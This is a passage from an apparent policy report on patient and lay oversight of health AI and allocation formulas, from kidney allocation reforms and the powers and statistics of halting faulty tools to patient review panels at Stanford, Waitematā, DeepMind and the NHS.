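Legal objections ended age matching, an idea that came out of public participation, regardless of what patients thought of it. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) explains that federal officials warned that age matching could violate the Act. John Friedewald, who chaired the kidney committee, told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had objected, "so we dropped it".

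After more than 50 simulation runs, the committee published its final plan in September 2012. The fifth of adult patients with the longest expected survival would get priority for the best fifth of kidneys. For most other kidneys, waiting time would still matter most. Age still mattered because it was one of four factors in the survival estimate. About 81% of candidates aged 26 to 35 qualified for the top group, compared with 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody over 55.

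The plan also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of from the day a patient joined the list. This helped people whom doctors had referred late, many of them from ethnic minorities. Eight public comments opposed the change, partly because it might weaken the incentive to refer patients early. The network's Minority Affairs Committee strongly supported it. The kidney committee found that capping the credit for time on dialysis would disproportionately hurt minority patients, and left the proposal unchanged. The patient group Dialysis Patient Citizens welcomed it in *OPTN/UNOS Approves New Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation Policy*.

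The board approved the new system in June 2013. OPTN's *Executive Summary of the Minutes* (2013) lists 37 members in attendance but gives no vote count, so it does not show whether the lay votes made a difference. The rules took effect on 4 December 2014, 11 years after the review began. Robinson reports that the racial gap in the monthly chance of a transplant then narrowed greatly.

Patients probably had the most influence through the public forums, where they made the unfairness to older people hard to ignore. Professionals chaired the committee, designed every option and held about half of the board's seats. Lawyers ruled out age matching. Robinson calls the result "earned, mutual acquiescence", meaning that people accepted a compromise they had helped to make. He doesn't claim that they reached a consensus.

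The decade of consultation largely missed one source of unfairness, the division of the country into donation zones. The typical wait for a kidney was more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued because a lung from nearby New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there. Within days, her lawsuit led the network to replace the zones for lungs with circles around donor hospitals, and the network later did the same for kidneys. A health AI board should expect that people who lose a vote may go to court and will sometimes be right.

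### Taking race out of kidney function estimates

Doctors use a formula to estimate kidney function from a blood test. American laboratories long used versions that raised the result for Black patients by about 16% to 18%, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*. Adults who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a transplant only when their estimate falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 was given about 21, and could not start building up waiting time until the disease got worse.

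Professionals led the removal of race from formulas for estimating kidney function. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* describes how the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020, which recommended a formula without race. In June 2022 the OPTN made race-neutral formulas compulsory for new registrations. Public criticism of race-based medicine probably helped, but it is unclear how much patients influenced the task force.

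The new formula did not restore the waiting time that Black patients already on the list had lost under the old one. OPTN's Minority Affairs and Kidney Transplantation committees proposed a remedy in August 2022, according to The Alliance, an organ donation group. It took effect on 5 January 2023. Every kidney programme had a year to review its list, tell all its candidates about the policy and apply for the lost time on behalf of those eligible. OPTN (2024) required each programme to confirm in writing that it had done so.

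From January 2023 to June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues summarised in HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, but the study compared trends and was not a randomised trial. epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) describes the increase as short-term. One candidate, Craig Merritt, received a kidney in 2023 a few days after learning that he would be credited with four years of waiting time, according to the American Kidney Fund.

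Others missed out because the evidence no longer existed or nobody could find it. At one transplant centre, 109 of the 274 Black patients eligible for a correction had received one by April 2024. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* found that another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory records and nine had died. Under a June 2025 notice from OPTN (2025), programmes must still check the eligibility of each registered candidate and tell the patient the outcome of an application within ten business days.

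If a board orders a change to a care-allocation score, the corrected formula will help patients ranked from then on, but those the old formula ranked too low may still be without a nurse visit. The board's order should therefore also require the hospital to find and reassess these patients, and to keep the old scores and records until it has finished.

### Britain's liver score

British transplant services have faced almost the opposite complaint from the one Grawe made in Dallas. Their score for allocating livers compares a patient's expected survival over five years with and without a transplant. The AI Snake Oil newsletter article *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* raises the possibility that it does. A five-year limit can have that effect because the score counts only the first five years for a 30-year-old who might live another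 four decades.

It is unclear whether patients have helped revise the British score. The American life-years plan counted a whole lifetime, which put older people at a disadvantage, but a five-year limit can put younger people at a disadvantage. How many years to count is a value judgement, and lay members could vote on it after an analyst had simulated the effects of counting five years, ten years and a lifetime.

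## The power to halt: triggers, procedure and the cost of being wrong

Fixing a faulty sepsis alert can take months. If the alert may be hurting patients in the meantime, a board needs a way to stop it within hours and investigate afterwards, although stopping it also takes away its correct warnings.

Lay boards have almost no record of halting health AI. In the known cases, hospital managers, a charity, companies and courts made the decision, often after nurses, patients or journalists had complained.

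### Who has switched off health AI

The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. A researcher recalls in IHPI's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured alerts at Michigan and three other health systems using the same Epic software. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

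The nurses were right about the volume of alerts, but many of the alerts may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker. Wong and colleagues did not measure the alerts' accuracy. A board that acted only on a fall in accuracy might have left the software running, so complaints about workload should also be able to trigger a review.

Another study of the same software at Michigan, summarised by NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute, covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The software missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18% of patients. The records predated the pause, so the hospital could have found the weakness earlier if someone had had a duty to check.

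In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, disabled a chatbot called Tessa after national media covered its advice to users. According to the California State Assembly's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), researchers had built Tessa to follow fixed rules, and a 2022 study found that it reduced women's concerns about their weight and shape. Cass, the company that hosted it, later added generative AI, reportedly without telling the charity. Some of Tessa's messages then encouraged dieting, which is dangerous for people at risk of an eating disorder.

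If the charity had been told of the update, it could have tested the new version first. Restoring the older version might have kept the benefit the researchers had found. Instead, people lost the chatbot altogether, at about the time the charity was closing its telephone helpline.

Courts have stopped formulas that decide how much home care people get. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgement with a formula in part of its Medicaid programme, and some disabled people lost many of their weekly care hours. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in 2017 protecting the patients who had sued (Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood). A trial judge barred the formula in 2018 because the state had not given the public proper notice. In Idaho, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that a formula for the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities was so arbitrary that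 it violated their right to due process. These rulings were binding, but patients had to find lawyers and wait years for a final decision.

Monument Health, a hospital group in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' medical questions, over privacy concerns. It had discovered that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). Its chief information officer then faced objections. More than 950,000 American clinicians had used OpenEvidence by June 2026, but the study that counted them did not establish whether the tool's answers were accurate or helped patients. Monument Health therefore had little evidence of what its patients would lose without it.

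Many halts are purely commercial. Bruce (2026) reports in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that health systems have dropped tools because patients ignored them or Epic's products made them redundant. Officials made the decision in two other cases, when the English NHS paused its Foresight model and when Amsterdam stopped its welfare pilot.

Manufacturers correct or withdraw medical devices through recalls. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) cites a review that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. A board should therefore check a new tool well before the end of its first year.

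### How committees stop clinical trials

Clinical trials have the best-developed procedure for stopping something harmful in health care. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, examines a trial's results while it is running. The researchers usually don't know which patients are getting the new treatment, so the committee may be the only group able to see that those patients are doing worse. Advisers to the NIH formally proposed such committees in 1967.

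Data monitoring committees make recommendations, and the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, decides whether to follow them. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, sets out this division. A committee most often recommends continuing the trial unchanged, but it can also recommend modifying, temporarily suspending or ending it. A written charter fixes the committee's quorum, its meeting schedule and the data it will receive.

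Some trials make it awkward for researchers to ignore their monitoring committee. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, the protocol of a bowel cancer trial, leaves the final decision to the researchers but requires them to notify the ethics committee whenever they don't follow the monitoring committee's advice. A hospital that won't give its community board binding power could accept a similar duty to notify a regulator when it doesn't follow the board's advice.

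The same protocol sets numerical limits in advance, which makes them harder to loosen once results arrive. The trial stops after the first check if fewer than half the patients in the experimental group complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than in the comparison group.

The FDA advises that stopping a trial for harm usually takes less proof than stopping it for benefit. It also wants monitoring committees to see data on benefit when they consider harm, since a treatment that injures some patients may still save more. If a benefit seems to be emerging, a committee may need firmer evidence of harm before it acts. A health AI board couldCould follow the same approach without keeping its findings secret. *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)* describes a committee that tells the trial's leaders only whether to continue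 or stop, because knowing the interim results could bias their work. A sepsis alert in routine use is not part of an experiment that could be biased this way, so its board can publish what it finds.

A trial also has a comparison group, which a hospital that runs an alert on every ward does not. Without one, harm is hard to judge. Reuters describes the case of TruDi, a system that guides surgeons' instruments during sinus operations. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021, and the FDA had by then received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured by November 2025. The system's current owner says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The reports aren't enough to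 determine whether it did, partly because they don't give the number of operations with and without the AI. A hospital can avoid this problem by introducing a tool on a few wards at a time, preferably chosen at random, and comparing them with the others.

### Twelve checks and one false alarm

Monthly checks raise the risk of a false alarm in the same way as comparisons between many patient groups. Suppose the board's analyst tests every month whether a sepsis alert has made patients' outcomes worse, and uses the common 5% level. A harmless alert then has a 95% chance of passing each month. Its chance of failing at least one of twelve independent tests is:

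1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46, or 46%

If its tests were independent, a board that withdrew a system after any failed test would withdraw about 46% of its harmless systems within a year. Tests in a rolling twelve-month review aren't independent because they reuse the same patients, so their combined false alarm rate is lower than 46% but still above 5%.

To bring the yearly false-alarm rate down to 5%, the analyst has to test each month at a level of about 0.43%. This stricter test will miss more real harm. A harmful alert with a 64% chance of failing the ordinary test in any month has only about a 26% chance of failing the strict one. The average wait for a failed test rises from 1.6 months to 3.8, leaving patients at risk for about two more months.

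Trial committees use different thresholds for stopping a trial early. *The EPICS Trial*, a study of community health care in rural Guinea-Bissau, uses the Peto-Haybittle rule, under which stopping early requires very strong evidence, commonly a p-value below 0.1%. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if the treatment made no difference.) The committee also weighs risks, benefits and outside evidence. *Study protocol for ACTIVE study*, for a trial of a treatment for bleeding in the brain, plans a safety check after only ten patients. The committee will consider stopping if the p-value is below 20%, but the threshold isn't binding.

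A health AI board can suspend software briefly on limited evidence but require strong evidence to withdraw it permanently. A false alarm then leaves patients without the software for a few weeks.

### How likely must harm be?

A board will often have to vote before it knows whether a system is harmful. Let *p* be the probability that it is. Suppose a harmful system causes *h* more injuries a month than fallback care would, while a useful one prevents *b* injuries that fallback care would not. Leaving the system on is then expected to cause *p* × *h* injuries a month and to prevent (1 − *p*) × *b*. Suspension is better when:

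*p* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *b*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *b* / (*b* + *h*)

With *b* = 2 and *h* = 3, the board should suspend the system when the probability of harm exceeds 2/5, or 40%. With *b* = 1 and *h* = 9, it should suspend above 1/10, or 10%. If the board thinks each system has a 25% chance of causing harm, it should leave the first running and suspend the second, even though both are probably useful.

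After a failed statistical test, this probability depends on how common harmful alerts are. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts are harmful. At the 5% level, about 6.4 of the harmful alerts will fail the test in a given month, as will 4.5 of the 90 harmless ones. The probability that a failed alert is harmful is then 6.4/10.9, or about 59%, which is high enough for suspension in either example. If only 2 of the 100 alerts were harmful, the probability would be about 21%, and the board would suspend the second system but not the first.

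The rule counts every injury equally, although a death matters more than a needless blood test. It also adds patients together, which can hide the harm an alert does to a small group when it helps most people. A halt for that group alone, or on one ward, might then be better than a general one. The rule also leaves out the disruption of switching procedures, what the board could learn by waiting a little longer, and the patients elsewhere who would benefit from the evidence.

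The estimates of *b* and *h* will often be rough. ECRI (2026), an American patient safety organisation, reports that no central system tracks how often health AI makes mistakes. In its survey of 124 people, mostly quality, safety and risk managers, 31% said they had seen an output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, and another 35% weren't sure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. A survey this small can't show how common errors are, but the number of unsure answers suggests that many hospitals aren't keeping track. The analyst can try a low and a high estimate and see whether both lead to the same vote.

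### From the first call to restart

The following timetable is one workable design for a hospital board. Its limits are proposals, and an insurer or a small clinic might need different ones.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit | What happens if they miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vote | A panel of two patient members and one clinician, on call | 24 hours after a request | The system goes off if it has crossed a limit set in advance; otherwise it stays on |
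| Switch-off | The hospital's on-call engineer | 2 hours after the order | The developer disables the software under its contract |
| Confirmation | The full board | 14 days after the switch-off | The suspension lapses |
| Investigation | The analyst, with the hospital and developer | 60 days after confirmation | The system stays off if the hospital or developer has withheld evidence; otherwise the suspension lapses |
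| Final vote | The full board | 14 days after the investigation | The suspension lapses |

Any two board members, the analyst, the clinical owner, or any ten patients or staff could request an emergency vote. Staff need this right because they will often notice a problem first, as the Michigan nurses did. The hospital can always suspend a system itself, and EU law requires it to in some cases.

**What counts as a trigger.** The board should list its triggers before the software goes live. They might include:

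- a death or serious injury in which the software may have played a part
- a detection rate below the agreed minimum for any patient group, or an AEGIS alarm
- a doubling in the share of patients who set off an alert
- an update that the developer did not announce
- audit data more than ten working days late

Any two of the three panel members can order a suspension, so the two patients can act without the clinician. The full board then confirms it by a simple majority, if the attendance rule for patient members is met. Permanent withdrawal could require two thirds of the votes, because patients might lose a useful tool for years.

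The first limit is short because even a well-meant suspension can be wrong. Over 14 days, switching off a system that prevents two injuries a month would lead to about one extra injury, compared with about 1.4 from leaving on a system that causes three a month.

**Who switches off the AI.** Board members don't need direct access to the system, but someone has to switch it off when they order a halt. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight can create an illusion of control when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. The hospital should name an engineer on every shift to carry out the order and should rehearse the switch-off twice a year. If the developer hosts the software, its contract has to require it to act just as quickly.

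Staff can often hide the software's output without shutting the software down. In a sample monitoring routine in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (Joseph, 2025), a breach of a safety limit alerts the clinical owner and technical staff and triggers a return to an earlier version or a move to "shadow mode", in which the software runs silently, as in a retest. The analyst could then use shadow mode to count the cases that the software catches and staff miss, and so estimate *b* more accurately. The routine doesn't notify any patients, so a hospital that used it would have to add the board to the list of people it alerts.

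Before a health AI tool launches, there has to be a fallback in case the board halts it, with enough staff to provide it. If the board halts a sepsis alert, nurses could check each patient's temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure against a short list at set times. Doctors and nurses could replace a care-allocation score by referring patients themselves, although people who rarely see a doctor might then miss out. At an insurer, human reviewers would take over from the claims tool. If they can't keep up, the insurer should approve urgent requests automatically, because otherwise the halt would delay the treatment that the board is trying to protect.

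The hospital could appeal to an outside commission of three members, formed in the way the Dutch law sets out. The commission would have ten working days to decide whether the board could reasonably have ordered the halt. The system would stay off during the appeal unless the hospital showed that fallback care was putting patients in greater danger. The developer could give evidence, but the commission wouldn't consider its lost income.

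Before a halted system can restart, the hospital has to explain what went wrong and show that the problem is gone for every patient group. The repaired system goes through the same silent retest and one-ward release as any other change, and the hospital again has to reassess the patients the fault harmed. If the investigation finds a false alarm, the board should restart the system at once and publish the reason, so that it can adjust the trigger.

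### Approval that continues or expires

Even with a halt procedure, the board has to notice the problem. If use continues unless the board objects, every delay helps the deployer, because a hospital that sends its data late keeps its software running in the meantime.

A hospital has a reason to deliver evidence on time if its permission to use a tool expires unless the board renews it. The Navajo board's one-year research permits work this way. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, has proposed something similar for health AI. *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout* (Yesil, 2026) reports that NICE's draft guidance would allow five prostate imaging tools to be used for two years while hospitals gather evidence, but only as a second reader of the scans.

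But expiry makes the board's own failures dangerous. If illness or vacant seats prevent a vote, the hospital would have to switch off a good sepsis alert for no medical reason. Renewals also take time. A hospital that renews 40 tools every year would bring an average of more than three to each monthly meeting, and a three-hour meeting would allow less than an hour for each, even with nothing else on the agenda.

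A board could set approvals to expire only for tools that can cause serious injury or deny somebody care, and let other tools continue unless it objects. The first approval might last six months, because many recalls come in the first year, and later approvals might last a year. If the hospital has delivered its evidence on time and the board fails to vote, the approval should continue for another 30 days, but only once.

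### The halted HIV prevention trials

The main objection to a power to halt is that it will delay useful care. There is too little evidence from health AI to test this, but a dispute over HIV drug trials comes close to a test. In 2004 and 2005, researchers wanted to find out whether a daily tenofovir pill, already used to treat HIV, could also prevent infection. Activists opposed some of the trials but had no formal power over them. Governments made the binding decisions in Cambodia and Cameroon.

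The Cambodian trial planned to recruit 960 sex workers, according to *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon*. International activists and local representatives of the participants protested at an AIDS conference in Bangkok in July 2004, and Cambodia's prime minister closed the trial before it had recruited anyone. The protesters objected to the quality of counselling, the lack of medical care and insurance for women who became infected or suffered side effects, and the community's small role in designing the trial.

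Cameroon's health ministry halted a trial with 400 participants in February 2005. Activists alleged that the trial had only five counsellors. Singh and Mills (2005) report in *The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* that an official inquiry rejected rumours that researchers had injected women with HIV. The inquiry recommended letting the trial resume once the sponsors had corrected certain administrative faults. In March the sponsor itself closed its Nigerian trial, in consultation with its monitoring committee, because the local team couldn't meet the required standards.

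Singh and Mills argue that sensational reporting and poorly informed protest put a promising form of prevention at risk while some five million people a year were catching HIV. Tenofovir did turn out to work for people who took it. *The promises and challenges of pre-exposure prophylaxis* (Cáceres, Koechlin and colleagues, 2015) lists later trials of the drug, alone or combined with a second one. Among women, the pills reduced infections by 66% in one trial and 49% in another. Two other trials in women found no clear benefit, probably because few participants took the pills regularly. The United States approved the two-drug pill for prevention in 2012.

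It is hard to say how long the halts delayed evidence on the drug. Trials in Ghana, Botswana, Thailand and the United States went ahead, and the Cameroonian trial was testing only safety. The Cambodian trial was also meant to test whether the drug worked, so losing it probably mattered more. It might have shown a large benefit years earlier, or none if the women had rarely taken the pills. Most people who stood to gain from an early result were not in the trials, and the suspension rule above would have left them out.

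The reply to the objection is that the trials had real faults. *HIV prevention clinical trials’ community engagement guidelines* attributes the disputes to unethical design and procedures that HIV advocates had documented. Act Up-Paris, which led protests against both halted trials, supported tenofovir research in general. In May 2005, funders and community representatives agreed on an immediate review of trial designs, and the United Nations AIDS programme later helped produce new ethical guidelines. Continuing a disputed trial also had drawbacks. The Thai trial among people who inject drugs continued despite complaints that it didn't provide clean needles. It found a 49% reduction in infections, but organisations of people who inject drugs still reject its conclusions, according to Cáceres and colleagues.

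Better halting procedures might have protected participants and lost less research. The Cambodian health ministry gave no official reasons for its halt, so the researchers had no list of faults to correct. Cameroon's inquiry set conditions for a restart, but Cáceres and colleagues record the trial as cancelled. A board that suspends a sepsis alert should publish with its order the reasons, the conditions for a restart and the date by which it must vote again.

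## Lay reviewers inside health systems: Stanford, New Zealand and the English NHS

A few health systems let patients review AI tools before staff start using them, and the English NHS has lay people on some of the committees that oversee its data and software. These bodies are the closest health AI has to community boards, but nearly all of them can only advise, so their records mostly show whether managers and officials followed their advice.

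### How many AI committees include patients?

In *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) reviewed 29 articles on governing AI in health care. The articles generally recommended a committee of patients, clinicians, data scientists, ethicists and lawyers. Hussein and colleagues' summary of the recommendation does not specify how many seats or what share of the votes patients should have.

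Practice is well behind the guidance. For *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science*, the leaders of 36 American research centres reported who takes part in their decisions about generative AI. Twenty-one also answered for an affiliated hospital. Senior leaders took part most often, at 34 of the 36 centres, followed by computing staff, researchers and doctors. Nurses, patients and community representatives took part significantly less often than senior leaders.

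The survey covers research centres rather than ordinary hospitals, and "taking part" could mean anything from voting to answering an email. It is unclear how many hospital AI committees have even one patient member. Mello, Nag and colleagues write in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (2026) that American health care organisations largely exclude patients from AI governance. They have experience with one of the exceptions, a patient panel at Stanford.

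### Stanford's Patient Partner Panel

Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system in California, started its panel in autumn 2024 with ten patients. According to Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, they came from an existing programme for patients and families who work with the hospital. They differ in health, disability, ethnicity, age and occupation. Some had long careers in computer science, and others were new to AI. Stanford trained them in person, invites them to further events on AI and pays them for their time. By April 2026 it had recruited 14 patients, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*.

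The panel reviews one tool at a time:

1. The hospital's ethics team writes a plain-English explanation of the tool. It covers what the tool does, why its backers want it, what they know about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff.
2. Four panel members discuss the tool in a video call with a moderator. They talk through the ethical problems they foresee and how they would like the hospital to deal with them.
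3. Ethicists analyse the transcript, add what they have learned from clinicians and developers, and draft recommendations for the hospital's leaders.
4. All the panel members can read the draft and suggest revisions.

If one group of four met each month, each of the 14 patients would discuss three or four tools a year. That is a modest workload, but a group of four can easily miss a point of view. If two of the 14 members had a disability and Stanford chose each group at random, 49% of groups would include neither of them. Absent members can comment in the fourth step, but by then the ethicists have already framed the problem.

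The patients on the panel see what the ethics team includes in its explanation. If nobody had tested a sepsis alert on older patients, a careful team would tell the panel, but the panel could not order the test. Its advice also does not bind the hospital's leaders.

Michelle Mello and three colleagues report that patients give useful advice without delaying the assessments, and that people who have spent a lot of time in the hospital, in particular, can point out problems in the workflow around a tool. This is plausible, but Stanford's descriptions of the panel include no example of a tool that the hospital altered, delayed or dropped on the patients' advice. Mello and one of the colleagues, Danton Char, helped develop the programme, and the hospital helped pay for the research.

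The third step also makes the patients' influence hard to trace. Leaders receive one set of recommendations that combines the views of patients, clinicians and developers, so a change to a tool could have come from any of them. Stanford could solve this by publishing what the patients advised on each tool, what the leaders decided and why.

The Mayo Clinic, another large American hospital system, has a Health Data and Technology Advisory Board of patients and community members. Researchers, clinicians and managers can present a project to the board and hear its concerns. The board has also developed a framework for assessing AI projects. According to *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, the board advises the clinic's leaders, while a different board assesses whether an AI tool is suitable for clinical use. That division limits the patients' role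 even as advisers.

### Waitematā's AI Governance Group

In New Zealand, patients and Māori, the country's Indigenous people, have places on the same committee as technical experts. In *An example of governance for AI in health services*, Whittaker, Dobson and colleagues (2023) describe the AI Governance Group at Waitematā, their own public health district in Auckland, which serves about 650,000 people. The group has members from 11 areas, including consumers, Māori health, Pacific Island health, law, privacy, clinical governance, analytics and outside expertise in AI.

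The article doesn't specify how many people come from each area or whether the Māori and Pacific members are residents or health service staff. Unless consumers have far more seats than the other areas, they are a small minority.

The group first asks whether AI is appropriate for the problem, then works through a checklist with eight headings: consumer perspectives, Māori perspectives, equity, ethics, clinical perspectives, data, technical guidance, and legal requirements. The questions depend on whether the project is a new idea, a request for data, or a tool ready for testing or use on patients. Developers have to be open about their data, methods and test results, and possibly about the algorithm itself.

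Under the Māori heading, the group treats data about Māori as a *taonga*, or treasure, that requires Māori governance. It asks whether Māori patients, clinicians, developers and communities have taken part in the work. Consumer and Māori interests have separate headings, so a developer can't satisfy the checklist with a general statement about ethics. The district separated them because it found that international frameworks didn't deal with them adequately.

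It is less clear whether the group can refuse a tool. Under its terms of reference, it provides "oversight and expert advice", which sounds advisory. But Whittaker and colleagues also describe an approval process and proposals that have to satisfy the consumer representatives, so a sceptical consumer member might be able to delay a project in practice. It is uncertain whether the district could overrule the group, or whether the group could outvote its consumers.

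The clearest recorded change is to the checklist, which the group tested on several proposals, including a tool for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal images and an early version of a score for the risk of going to hospital with COVID-19. The group then added questions about clinicians who are also developers or entrepreneurs, monitoring after launch, changes in a product's ownership, and ways to share the benefits with the public health system.

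Patients may have influenced these additions as research participants as well as members. The district had surveyed 1,377 patients, most of whom accepted the use of their pooled data to improve care under certain conditions. In 12 longer interviews, people became less comfortable when a company might profit. The new questions about ownership and shared benefits address that worry, although Whittaker and colleagues don't trace them to the interviews or to any particular member.

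They do not report the group rejecting any tool, and they expect to learn how well the system works only from later audits of individual tools. They also acknowledge that the process is time-consuming and that the Māori participants may not reflect the views of the wider Māori population.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

The English record begins with a panel set up by a developer. When DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, opened a health division in February 2016, it also announced a panel of independent reviewers. The division's first product, an app called Streams, alerted hospital staff to sudden kidney damage. It used a standard NHS formula rather than machine learning, but DeepMind was also developing AI to read eye scans and plan radiotherapy.

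The nine reviewers had far more freedom than most patient panels. In its first report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) describes almost unrestricted access to the division's work. The reviewers signed no confidentiality agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wanted. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which paid for a secretariat and outside experts of their choice. They commissioned a legal opinion, reviews by medical specialists and a security test that found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one moderate. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies to follow DeepMind's example. A year later the reviewers knew of only one similar panel at another company.

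DeepMind chose the members for their expertise and reputation, so this was not a patient panel. A former member of Parliament chaired it. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the company's founders, wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us", but the members had no power to make the company act.

Their remit also excluded the Royal Free, the London hospital group that used Streams. In late 2015 the group gave DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing the app. The reviewers' lawyers concluded that DeepMind had handled the data on the Royal Free's behalf, which left the Royal Free responsible for any breach of data protection law. Because the reviewers could not examine its conduct, they took the matter no further.

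The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, did have that authority. One day before the reviewers published their report, the ICO ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, and the hospital gave it formal undertakings. In response to the regulator, not the panel, DeepMind then conceded that it had focused on tools that doctors and nurses wanted and had given too little thought to being accountable to patients.

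In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) noted that DeepMind had dealt with the security weaknesses and published more of its hospital contracts since the first report. DeepMind had also set up a group of patients and carers to advise on its products, and the panel considered public engagement the area of greatest improvement. But it found that the group lacked diversity, and it objected to paying members in shopping vouchers instead of cash, which put the poorest at a disadvantage.

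DeepMind also changed Streams, taking up a proposal to filter alerts by medical department. The reviewers' experts had thought a yes/no button asking whether the clinician would see the patient was ambiguous, and DeepMind replaced it with three options, one of which kept the alert in the user's inbox until somebody had dealt with it. These are among the few recorded changes to a hospital product after an outside review. DeepMind was also testing the app with clinicians at the time, so it might have made some of the changes anyway.

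The reviewers foresaw the arrangement's main weakness when they asked in their 2018 report what would happen to DeepMind's promises if its management changed or if Alphabet, Google's parent company, ordered it to break them. They urged DeepMind to make its commitments more durable. DeepMind also kept the final decision on appointing new reviewers. Royal Free London later recorded that the move of Streams and its team to Google Health UK was announced in November 2018, five months after the report. The panel appears not to have outlasted the move. Although the reviewers had good access, nothing protected the panel from being dissolved.

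### Patients in the approval process

In 2022 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, published an algorithmic impact assessment for a planned NHS platform of medical images. A developer that wanted images to train its software would first write down whom the system might help or harm. It would then discuss this assessment with patients and members of the public in a workshop, and revise it. A committee would use the revised assessment to help decide whether to grant access.

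This design brings patients in early, when a developer can still change what the software predicts or whose scans it is trained on. Developers have a reason to listen because they need the committee's approval. But the patients in the workshop would not make the decision, and the assessment covers access to data, not whether a hospital should keep using the finished product. It is unclear whether any developer has had to complete an assessment to obtain NHS images.

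The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare in London is a consortium that develops and deploys health AI. Its Data Allocation Committee, made up of patients, clinicians, scientists and data protection experts, oversees proposals for new projects. In a guest article for Understanding Patient Data, two of the committee's patient members and the centre's head of AI ethics write that over four years they examined contracts and infrastructure plans, wrote guidance for developers and reviewed a large number of projects.

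The patients also meet the ethics lead in private to go through anything unclear in the committee's meetings. The ethics lead can then raise the patients' points at the next executive meeting without naming them. This is a simple remedy for the intimidation that lay members of research ethics committees have reported, but it makes the patients depend on one staff member to pass on their concerns accurately.

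Stephen, one of the patient members, judges public involvement in a project by whether "something has changed after the conversation". The article also recommends asking who has the final say. Both are good tests, but the article doesn't apply them to the committee itself. It names no project that the committee changed or refused, and doesn't explain whether the patients can be outvoted or the committee overruled.

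At individual NHS hospitals, data protection staff can block an AI project, a power that patients lack. *Data and data privacy impact assessments in the context of AI research* (Gilbert, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about AI trials at several hospitals. Each organisation responsible for the data has to complete its own assessment of the privacy risks, and a project can't go ahead until that organisation's information governance staff approve it. For AI in routine use, every hospital has to go through this process separately.

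One participant found it easier to test a new drug on humans for the first time than to evaluate an AI product already on the market. Participants attributed part of the caution to incentives, because staff who approve a project take on risk for themselves and their hospital but rarely get credit if it helps patients. Patients on a community board might weigh the same project differently, since they could benefit from a good tool as well as be harmed by a bad one. Gilbert and colleagues say that governance should include patients' views, but their workshop was for AI experts, data protection staff and people who work on national policy.

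### The advisers on NHS data

NHS England, the agency that runs the health service, controls access to the national collections of patient records and takes advice from the Advisory Group for Data. Until early 2023 another agency, NHS Digital, held the data and took advice from the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data. The new group took over when NHS Digital became part of NHS England. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on 5 June 2025, lists one application that the old group last discussed in December 2022 and the new group first discussed in March 2023.

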